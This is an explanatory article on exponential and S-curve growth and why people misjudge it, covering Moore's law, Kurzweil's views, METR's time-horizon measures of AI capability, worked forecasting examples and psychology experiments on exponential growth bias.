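# Exponential improvement in AI and robotics, and why recent history is a poor guide to it

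## What is an exponential improvement curve?

An exponential improvement curve describes a quantity that grows by a constant percentage in each period, so it doubles at equal intervals. The best-known case in technology is the number of components on a computer chip, which engineers doubled every year or two for decades. Researchers now report exponential curves in artificial intelligence (AI) for the computing power developers use to train a system, the money they invest, and the length of the tasks the finished systems can complete. Robots depend on motors, materials and factories as well as software, so they need not follow the same curve.

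### Adding and multiplying

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Here are two quantities that both start at 10:

| Period | Add 10 each period | Double each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 |
| 10 | 110 | 10,240 |

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. If one quantity doubles every period and another starts at the same size and adds that starting amount every period, the two are equal after one period. After three, the doubling quantity is twice as large as the other, and after ten it is 93 times as large. People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

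The formula for exponential growth is

y = y0 · 2^(t/T)

where y0 is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. When t equals T the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled once; when t is three times T it has doubled three times and stands at eight times its starting value. With T in months, the growth factor for a year is 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 12 months gives a factor of 2, one of 7 months gives about 3.3, and one of 4 months gives 8. These differences compound in their turn. Over three years the same three doubling times yield factors of 8, about 35 and 512, so a modest error in estimating T becomes a very large error in the forecast.

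A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles every T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 50% a year (g = 0.5) means a doubling about every 20 months.

### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart an exponential soon runs off the top of the page, and its early years lie flat along the bottom. Analysts therefore often use a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances are equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

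log2 y = log2 y0 + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line starts to flatten, the percentage growth is falling, even though the absolute gains may still be increasing. If it curves upwards, growth is faster than exponential.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used the early internet to show how much the choice of axis matters. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. Most people noticed only the later increase, though both were fourfold. The two increases are the same height on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the later one is a thousand times taller and the earlier one is invisible.

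The scale can also mislead by making setbacks look small. Gordon Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (2003) records a speech in which the Intel co-founder showed chip engineers a chart of the chip industry's revenue over 35 years and remarked that the dips did not look severe. During two of those dips, in 1974 and 1984–85, Intel cut a third of its workforce.

### Ceilings and S-curves

In the same speech Moore told his audience that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever". Many processes that begin exponentially slow down as they approach some limit, and the resulting shape is an S-curve. The usual mathematical example is the logistic function:

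y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, which the quantity approaches but never passes. The inflection point, t0, is when the absolute gain per period peaks and starts to shrink. In the logistic function, the quantity is then at exactly half its ceiling. The constant r sets how quickly the curve rises toward the ceiling.

Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the function is very nearly K · e^(r(t − t0)), an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. The percentage growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), so it is 99% of its initial value when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 50% when y is at half the ceiling.

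Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve that starts at 10, almost doubles each period at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. Over the first three periods it reaches 19.8, 38.8 and 74.8, where pure doubling would give 20, 40 and 80. Its largest gain comes between the sixth and seventh periods. By the tenth it reaches 912, while pure doubling would give 10,240. The two curves would be hard to tell apart from slightly noisy measurements of the first three periods, and the logistic is only one of many S-shaped curves that real growth might follow.

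### Moore's law and Kurzweil's two views

The habit of forecasting technology from a constant rate of doubling goes back to a short magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each, until so many chips come out defective that the cost rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had increased "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year" and saw no reason why the rate should not hold for at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's account of the forecast, *1965*, he had drawn his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, later named the trend Moore's law, though it is an observed trend, not a law of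 nature.

Ten years later, Moore separated the causes of the increase to see whether the curve could last. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, started from a single transistor in 1959 and counted sixteen annual doublings, an increase of about 65,000 times. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices, chiefly in wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at their old rates, but he thought the gains from clever design were nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four left. He therefore forecast that by the end of the decade the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two.

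Larger chips had supplied a little over four of the sixteen doublings, finer lines five, and cleverness nearly seven. Without cleverness, about nine doublings remain for every sixteen years, or one every 21 months, which is close to Moore's round figure. The smooth exponential was the product of three separate trends, and one of them, cleverness, had a visible end. Moore was about right about the new rate but wrong about when it would begin. He had expected yearly doubling to continue for another five years because of a type of memory chip he had seen in the laboratory. As he told the engineers in 2003, that chip disappointed and the slowdown came at once.

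Kurzweil turned this kind of forecast into a general thesis about technology. He argued that most people hold an "intuitive linear" view, in which the current rate of progress will continue, because recent experience dominates their memory and a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He instead held a "historical exponential" view, in which the rate of progress itself keeps growing, and concluded from it that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

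The distinction between the two views has held up better than Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which adds up to a little under 15,000 years of progress in a century. To reach 20,000, he also needed his claim that the acceleration is itself speeding up. He had data to support such a claim for computers. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the 20th century on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards instead of lying on a straight line. He had no comparable data for technology as a whole, because nobody has a unit for measuring a "year of progress".

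Moore and Kurzweil also disagreed about how long exponential improvement can last. Kurzweil accepted that each method, including chips, follows an S-curve, but he held that a new method takes over as the old one levels off, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially throughout this century. Moore told the engineers that exponentials end and that their job was to delay the end.

### Three things people call exponential

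Claims that "AI is growing exponentially" can refer to inputs, measured capability or effects in the world, and growth in one does not guarantee growth at the same rate in the next. Inputs, such as computing power and money, are the easiest to count. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024.

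Exponential growth in inputs doesn't always produce exponential growth in capability. If a test score rises by a fixed number of points each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the score. If capability rises as some power of the input, it also grows exponentially, but its doubling time can differ from the input's.

Capability itself is harder to measure, and two measures have become standard. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs. METR bases the figure mostly on tasks from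 software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the zero is arbitrary and a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as capable.

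The two measures give differently shaped curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The highest score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. So it isn't enough to say that progress is exponential without saying which quantity is doubling.

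It is easy to mistake growth in one measure for growth in capability in general. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from the seven-month doubling that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, since six years contain just over ten doublings. But the doubling is in the length of certain tasks, and it is not clear what "1,000 times as capable" would mean beyond that. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

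Effects in the world, such as output, jobs and profits, are a further step away. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks are far tidier than most paid work and need less background knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues collected forecasts of AI's effect on world output that range from marginal effects to explosive growth. They attribute this range largely to a disagreement between AI researchers, who expect systems that can perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and economists, most of whom do not.

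Over the 35 years that Moore charted in 2003, the number of transistors the chip industry sold per year grew by a factor of about 300 million, while its revenue grew by a factor of about 80. Both grew exponentially, at roughly 80% and 14% a year. Revenue grew more slowly mainly because the price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to about one five-millionth of a dollar. A forecast that assumed revenue would grow as fast as output would have been too high by a factor of several million.

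### Two opposite errors

One way to misjudge an exponential is linear extrapolation, which means adding the same absolute gain in every future period. Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view" amounts to this. If a system's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 1 hour to about 3.3 hours in a year. A forecaster who then adds another 2.3 hours for each of the next three years expects a time horizon of about 10 hours, but if the doubling continues, it will be about 116 hours.

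The opposite error is to assume that growth can continue at the same percentage forever. Moore gave two examples from his own projections. In 1975, half in jest, he had extrapolated the diameter of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and he remembered arriving at 56 inches. The industry was then using 3-inch wafers. He had also plotted the growth of his industry's revenue against the growth of world output and found that the lines crossed in 2017, which he said clearly couldn't happen.

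Both errors can occur on the same curve. Suppose two forecasters have seen only the first period of the earlier example, in which a quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 rises from 10 to 19.8. One projects a straight line and the other projects constant percentage growth. For the fifth period, they forecast 59 and about 300. The true value is 244, so the percentage forecast is much closer. For the tenth period, they forecast 108 and about 9,300. The true value is 912, so the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of eight and the percentage forecast is too high by a factor of ten.

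## Why does exponential growth look linear to someone looking back?

As Kurzweil observed, a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. A forecaster who plots a year of gains will usually find that a straight line fits them. That fit is weak evidence about the next few years, because most of the curve's bend lies beyond the last data point.

### Short stretches are nearly straight

With today's level set at 1 and time counted in doubling times, the formula for exponential growth is simply 2^t, which equals the sum

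2^t = 1 + 0.693t + 0.240t² + 0.056t³ + …

where 0.693 is ln 2. The first two terms make a straight line, and all the curvature is in the rest. A quarter of a doubling time from now, the curvature supplies only 8% of the gain. After one full doubling time it supplies 31%, and after four it supplies more than 80%.

Statisticians often judge how well a line fits by a number called R². They add up the squared distances of the points from the line, divide by the squared distances of the points from their own average, and subtract the result from 1. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means that the line does no better than the average. Here is the R² of the best-fitting straight line through a perfect exponential, assuming many evenly spaced measurements with no error:

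| Doublings covered | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.62 |

When a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of exponential growth, R² falls short of 1 by roughly 0.008 times the square of the number of doublings, so a stretch twice as long has about four times the shortfall. Even so, a quantity that has quadrupled gives an R² of 0.97, which would usually pass for an excellent fit.

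When a straight line is fitted to exponential growth, the points at both ends lie above the line and those in the middle lie below it. With few measurements, a little noise hides this pattern. Suppose a quantity doubles from 100 to 200. Halfway through the period, a straight line between the two ends is at 150 and the exponential is at 141, a gap of 6%. Over two doublings, from 100 to 400, the midpoints are 250 and 200. The gap becomes hard to miss only over longer periods, such as four doublings, where the midpoints are 850 and 400.

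The uncertainty in measurements of AI is much larger than 6%. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the test results) of 117 to 480 minutes. The top of that range is about four times the bottom. A handful of measurements this uncertain, taken over one or two doublings, cannot show whether the underlying growth follows a straight line or a curve.

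Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress is slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and described progress since September 2024 as the "linear part" of that curve. From February to November 2025, the highest time horizon in their data rose from 56 to 173 minutes, or 1.6 doublings. A perfect exponential would also look straight over 1.6 doublings, and a straight line fitted to it would have an R² of about 0.98. The straightness of that stretch is therefore not evidence for or against exponential growth. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

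Predicting later data that has been hidden is a harder test of a curve than fitting data already seen. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures of AI capability, including the time horizon. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves predicted the hidden data well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

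### What the straight line costs

The highest straight-line forecast of an exponential is the tangent at the present, which assumes that growth will continue at today's absolute speed. A line through earlier points is less steep because growth was slower then. A forecaster rarely knows today's exact speed and is more likely to assume the last period's gain will repeat. The table compares both methods with the true curve, again with today's level set at 1.

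| Doubling times ahead | Repeat the last doubling's gain | Tangent | Exponential | Tangent too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 2 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 16 | 76% |

The tangent column is 1 + 0.693t, the linear part of the sum above. If the doubling time is seven months, the last row is a forecast for 28 months ahead.

The small error in the first row can do more harm than the large error in the last row, because it is easier to dismiss. A forecaster who checks the result after one doubling time finds that the forecast was 15% too low, which is easy to put down to noise or a lucky year. If the forecaster then draws a new tangent from the new level, the next forecast is also 15% too low. Someone who updates the line this often may never see an error large enough to discredit the method, and may still use it to plan five years ahead.

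Kurzweil's favourite example of the larger error was the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA in 15 years. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of one of his talks, many sceptics thought in the tenth year that they were being proved right, and were astounded when the project finished on schedule. If we assume for simplicity that the completed share doubled every year and reached 100% in year 15, it would have stood at about 3% in year 10, five doublings from completion. A sceptic who divided 3% by ten years would have expected the whole project to take 320 years. One who looked only at the latest year's gain would still have expected it to take another 62 years, rather than the five it needed.

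In the same talk, Kurzweil recommended studying the last twenty years for clues to the next ten. This helps, but it still understates the change ahead, even on his own assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the last decade brought one unit of progress, the decade before it brought half a unit and the next will bring two. The last twenty years therefore brought only three quarters as much change as the next ten will. If growth is purely exponential, the next decade will bring as much progress as the entire past.

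### Why there is no knee

On an ordinary chart, an exponential seems to have a point where slow growth turns into fast growth, which writers on technology often call the "knee". Its position depends on how high the vertical axis goes.

In the earlier example, a quantity doubles from 10 to 10,240 over ten periods. On a chart whose axis ends at 10,240, the curve seems to take off at around a tenth of the chart's height, which it passes 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. If the axis ends instead at 1,280, the level the quantity reached three doublings earlier, the curve leaves the top of the chart sooner and the apparent bend moves three doublings to the left, even though the data are the same. On a logarithmic axis, the curve has no bend.

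A chart of the last ten doublings looks the same whenever someone draws it, provided that the vertical axis ends at the latest value. Since 2^(t+1) = 2 · 2^t, waiting one doubling time doubles every value on the chart but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If a quantity doubles every seven months, growth therefore always appears to have taken off about two years ago. An analyst would have dated the take-off to 2020 when looking back from 2022, and would date it to 2024 when looking back from 2026.

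At every point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future steep. Four doubling times ago, the quantity was growing at a sixteenth of its present speed, and four doubling times from now it will be growing sixteen times as fast as it is now. An observer at any point could say that "hardly anything happened until recently", so this impression is no evidence that the present is a turning point.

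If growth is not truly exponential, its curve can have a real bend, which also shows on a logarithmic axis. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by Modis, reinterprets Kurzweil's term "knee" as the start of a slowdown, when an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it has been following. Modis estimates that the growth still to come at that point is only about ten times the growth already achieved. This is roughly consistent with the logistic function, which is 10% below the corresponding exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

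### A forecast from two measurements

METR's time horizons provide a real example of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. Suppose a forecaster used only these two values to predict the time horizon of a leading model on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

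*Today's Usage Gripe* (2006), a blog post on the misuse of the word "exponential", points out that almost any function fits a "before" and an "after" equally well. A forecaster with only those two points has to get the shape of the curve from elsewhere.

A straight line gains 154 minutes in the 164 days between the two releases, or 0.94 minutes a day. Over the next 182 days it adds 171 minutes and reaches 385. An exponential through the same two points grows by a factor of 3.57 in the first 164 days, doubling every 89 days, and reaches 878 minutes by the same date.

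The forecaster could also start at GPT-5 and borrow a doubling time from a longer record. METR has published several, including one of 207 days. In January 2026 it gave 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024.

| Method | Forecast for 5 February 2026 (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Straight line through both models | 385 |
| Exponential from GPT-5, doubling every 207 days | 394 |
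| Exponential from GPT-5, doubling every 131 days | 561 |
| Exponential through both models, doubling every 89 days | 878 |

METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. The straight line was too low by almost half, and the exponential through the same two points was too high by 22%. But the exponential with the 207-day doubling time was barely more accurate than the line, so for this forecast the choice of doubling time mattered as much as the choice of curve. The line did almost as well as the slower exponential because its slope was based on two models between which growth had been unusually fast, and that made up for its lack of curvature over the following six months.

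It would have been hard to choose the right doubling time in advance. In July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 came out, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeated the seven-month figure and gave four months as a possible faster doubling time for 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a four-month doubling time gives about 600 minutes. But the evidence for a faster rate was thin. Only six data points supported it in METR's original report, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the January 2026 update.

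The example also benefits from hindsight, because METR revised its set of test tasks in January 2026. On the older set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138. Extending those values in a straight line gives 229 minutes, and extending them exponentially gives 376. A forecaster in August 2025 would probably have expected much less than 719 minutes with either method.

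The three values are also not strictly comparable. The 60- and 214-minute values date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical error, lowering the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719-minute value includes the correction. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the straight line would predict 295 minutes and the exponential 548. The exponential forecast changes much more because it multiplies any error in its starting points.

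The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to decide between the forecasts. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so there was little left to show where its limit lay. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which includes all four forecasts in the table. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the model's time horizon dropped from 719 to 431 minutes, which is closer to the straight line than to the steep exponential. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR interpreted the drop as a sign of how strongly a few tasks can affect the result.

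The forecasts diverge quickly over a longer period. By 5 February 2027, the straight line reaches 12 hours, roughly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 a year earlier. Doubling every 207 days gives 22 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 248. The faster exponential is then 11 times as high as the slower one, which is less than twice as high as the straight line.

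## Do people and expert forecasters underestimate exponential growth?

Most people underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and since the 1970s they have found it in judgements about pollution, savings and epidemics. Even people with an advanced education in mathematics show it, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review of this research. In AI, however, expert panels have expected too little progress on some measures, while some well-known forecasters who took exponential growth seriously have expected too much.

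### The pollution index

In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed psychology students at Penn State a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and asked them to predict the 1979 value by intuition. The numbers were rounded values of e^t, with t counted in years from 1969, so each is about 2.7 times the one before and the 1979 value would be about 22,000. Across the paper's experiments, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer with less than a tenth of the exponential value.

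The participants were not simply drawing straight lines. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up study, describes the error with a short formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b per period, people continue it as though the factor were

α · e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2 a person continues the index at 22% a year instead of 172%. From 148, it then reaches about 400 in 1979. Such a person still expects exponential growth, but at far too low a rate. As the study's title states, a longer series doesn't help.

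The pollution question is seriously flawed as evidence because its five numbers do not determine the sixth. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five values and reaches only 4,353 in 1979. A student who followed that curve would appear to underestimate growth by 80%, even though the answer fits the data. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave no details of their other series, so later researchers, including critics, have had to work from this one example.

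The participants may also have had a good reason to answer low. People who have seen S-curves level off may expect other growth to do the same, a habit psychologists call "trend damping". This habit can be sensible outside an experiment even if it looks like a mistake in one. A fairer test has to tell participants how fast the quantity grows and for how long.

### Growth rates and doubling times

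Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report a test of this kind from the first wave of COVID-19. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, about a country with 974 infections. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked participants not to use a calculator. They gave one randomly chosen group the daily growth rate as a percentage and the other the doubling time. Apart from rounding, the two figures described the same growth.

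In the slower scenario, infections grew by 9% a day or doubled every eight days. In the faster one, they grew by 26% a day or doubled every three days. The students estimated how many infections there would be after 30 days in each scenario and how many the country would avoid by moving from the faster growth to the slower.

| Question | True answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time | Share too low, growth rate | Share too low, doubling time |
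|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Faster growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Infections avoided | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

In the faster scenario, someone who thinks purely linearly and adds 26% of the original 974 cases each day would predict about 8,600 infections. The median answer of 15,000, which corresponds to growth of about 9.5% a day, is much closer to that than to a million. The group given the doubling time answered as though infections doubled every 3.7 days instead of every three. That is a far smaller error in the rate, but their median was still too low by a factor of four.

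Trend damping cannot explain the gap between the groups. Participants were assigned to them at random, so both groups had equal reason to expect an epidemic to slow down. The gap probably arises because doubling times make the calculation easier. A patient person can work out in their head that ten doublings multiply the number of cases by about a thousand, but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power that way. Schonger and Sele therefore recommend converting percentages with the rule of 72, in which dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time.

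Students did worst on the question about avoided infections. The slower scenario ends with only about 13,000 cases, so slowing the growth prevents almost 99% of the infections. Hardly anyone's answer came close to that. Schonger and Sele's first report on the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), compares each student's answer with the difference between that student's two forecasts. Among those who saw the question about avoided infections first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a number smaller than their own forecasts implied.

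This error could matter more than the basic one, because planners usually have to compare one growth rate with another. Someone with these students' intuition would see the difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time as minor, although the two forecasts differ about fifteenfold after three years.

### People trust their own estimates too much

Before they finished, the Swiss students judged how the other participants had done on the faster scenario. In the growth-rate group, 83% thought most of the others had answered too low, as did 91% of the doubling-time group. So most of the students knew about the bias, even though most had shown it themselves.

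Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured how common the strongest form is. They describe a person's belief about growth at rate g over t periods as a mixture of the true curve and a straight line:

a · (1 + g)^t + (1 − a) · (1 + gt)

When a is 1, the person's belief is correct, and when a is 0, the person ignores compounding altogether. Savings earning 7% a year grow 7.6-fold in 30 years, but someone with an a of 0 expects them to grow 3.1-fold. In a sample representative of the US population, whose participants were paid for accuracy, about a third were in the fully biased group. People with a stronger bias had also accumulated fewer assets, though other differences between savers may explain part of this correlation.

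*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a later laboratory experiment in which participants overestimated how well they had answered questions about exponential growth. They also overestimated their ability to solve the questions with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff conclude that, because of this overconfidence, people who underestimate compounding buy too little of the advice that would correct them.

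In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) seem to have found the opposite. Their participants also overrated their own accuracy, but on average they offered more for the use of a calculator than it was worth to them, often far more. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator fixes, from conceptual errors, which it doesn't, such as misunderstanding compounding or getting lost in a complex problem. The amount people offered was barely related to how much the calculator helped them. Even so, both experiments show that people do not know where their errors come from.

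### Charts, corrections and short lessons

Researchers used the coronavirus epidemic to test ways of correcting this bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants had just lived through those days, with case numbers constantly in the news, so they were misjudging the recent past, and extrapolating from it more carefully would not correct a forecast. In the same study, correcting the misperception increased support for social distancing. Researchers in Germany also reported, in *Boosting the Understanding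 and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, that short educational prompts could reduce the bias and raise approval of the measures.

People predict exponential growth better from logarithmic charts. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people underestimated an epidemic's growth most when it was at an advanced stage and shown on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic chart their estimates were much more accurate, and on target for growth rates of around 31%. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots, some of them noisy. Participants extended linear trends precisely but underestimated noisy exponential ones, whether they pointed to the next value or named a number. A logarithmic axis and knowledge of mathematics both reduced the error.

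According to *Highlights in psychology*, an editorial that summarises experiments by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, people make more mistakes when they describe a logarithmic graph, but an ordinary one misleads them when they make predictions. A brief mathematics lesson reduced both problems. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias that Levy and Tasoff measured in their US sample.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, showed people the inverse of a growing quantity. For example, when a population doubles, the land available per person halves. People made considerably smaller errors with these falling series than with rising ones. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers.

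### AI forecasts that were too low

Unlike these participants, AI forecasters have calculators, know the published doubling times and have more than a minute to think, but some of their forecasts have still been too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The median forecast for the best 2026 score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was 14%, but AI systems have already scored 33%. The panels also expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and it reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. FRI concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

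There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the errors we discover early are mostly underestimates, because a score can pass a year-end forecast in May, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Second, the programming score is a percentage capped at 100, so it can't grow exponentially for long. An expert who underestimated it misjudged AI but may still have understood exponential growth.

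The time-horizon forecast is more revealing because it implies a growth rate. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's 80% time horizon, in August 2025, was about 25 minutes. Reaching 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 would take about three doublings in 17 months, or one every five and a half to six months. This is a rough figure, because METR has since changed its test tasks, but it is slightly faster than the seven-month doubling METR reported for the period since 2019. The median forecaster apparently expected exponential growth to continue, but more slowly than it did. The forecast will be right if the 80% time horizon stays at its May level for the rest of the year. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will end the year at about 6 hours, and if it doubles every four months, it will pass 10 hours.

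AI researchers, like the Swiss students, gave very different answers when a question was worded differently. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When Grace and colleagues instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, and no plausible disagreement about doubling times would explain a 69-year gap. The survey doesn't show which wording, if either, produced a good forecast.

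### The comparison with early COVID-19

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known case that public discussion of AI repeats the laboratory error. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he compared it with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility even though case numbers already indicated one. He argued that commentators on AI notice that today's systems still make mistakes and infer that they will not do the work of experts for a long time, or ever. He relied partly on METR's time horizons and predicted that by mid-2026 AI systems would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day.

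This prediction came true early on METR's measure, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though that measurement was very uncertain. Schrittwieser's method of extending a measured trend by a year or so therefore produced a good forecast, which an impression of the latest product would not have.

The comparison with epidemics is weaker than the forecast. Epidemiologists know that an epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others, and that growth must slow as people become immune or stay at home. Nobody has an equally simple account of why AI time horizons double, or of what would make them stop. Schrittwieser gave examples of commentary he thought mistaken but did not measure how common it was. He works for a company that sells AI systems, which is a reason to check his argument but does not make it wrong.

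### AI forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. It projected that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Gradings of the scenario's early predictions, including the authors' own, put actual progress at about 65% to 75% of the forecast pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years ahead would take 32 to 37 months to arrive.

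That error is modest in dates but large in levels. If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every four months, the forecast is for it to grow by a factor of 64 in two years. At 65% to 75% of that pace, it doubles every five to six months and grows by a factor of 15 to 23, so the forecast is about three or four times too high. A straight-line forecast, which repeats the gain of the first four months, would give a factor of only 7, which is too low by a factor of two or three.

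On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the expected date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026. On 26 July 2026 it stood at August 2028. Weakly general AI here means a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. AI systems improved quickly during this period, so the later date suggests that many users had expected even faster improvement.

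However, a forecast date that moves later is weaker evidence of past optimism than it seems. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait is always about three years. Each year without the event therefore pushes the median date back by a year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising and made no mistake. The Metaculus question also requires someone to run all the tests on one system, so a delay in testing would push back the date regardless of what the system could do.

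Forecasts outside AI have failed in both directions too: energy agencies underestimated solar power for years, while carmakers promised self-driving cars far too early.

### Whether the laboratory error explains the forecasts

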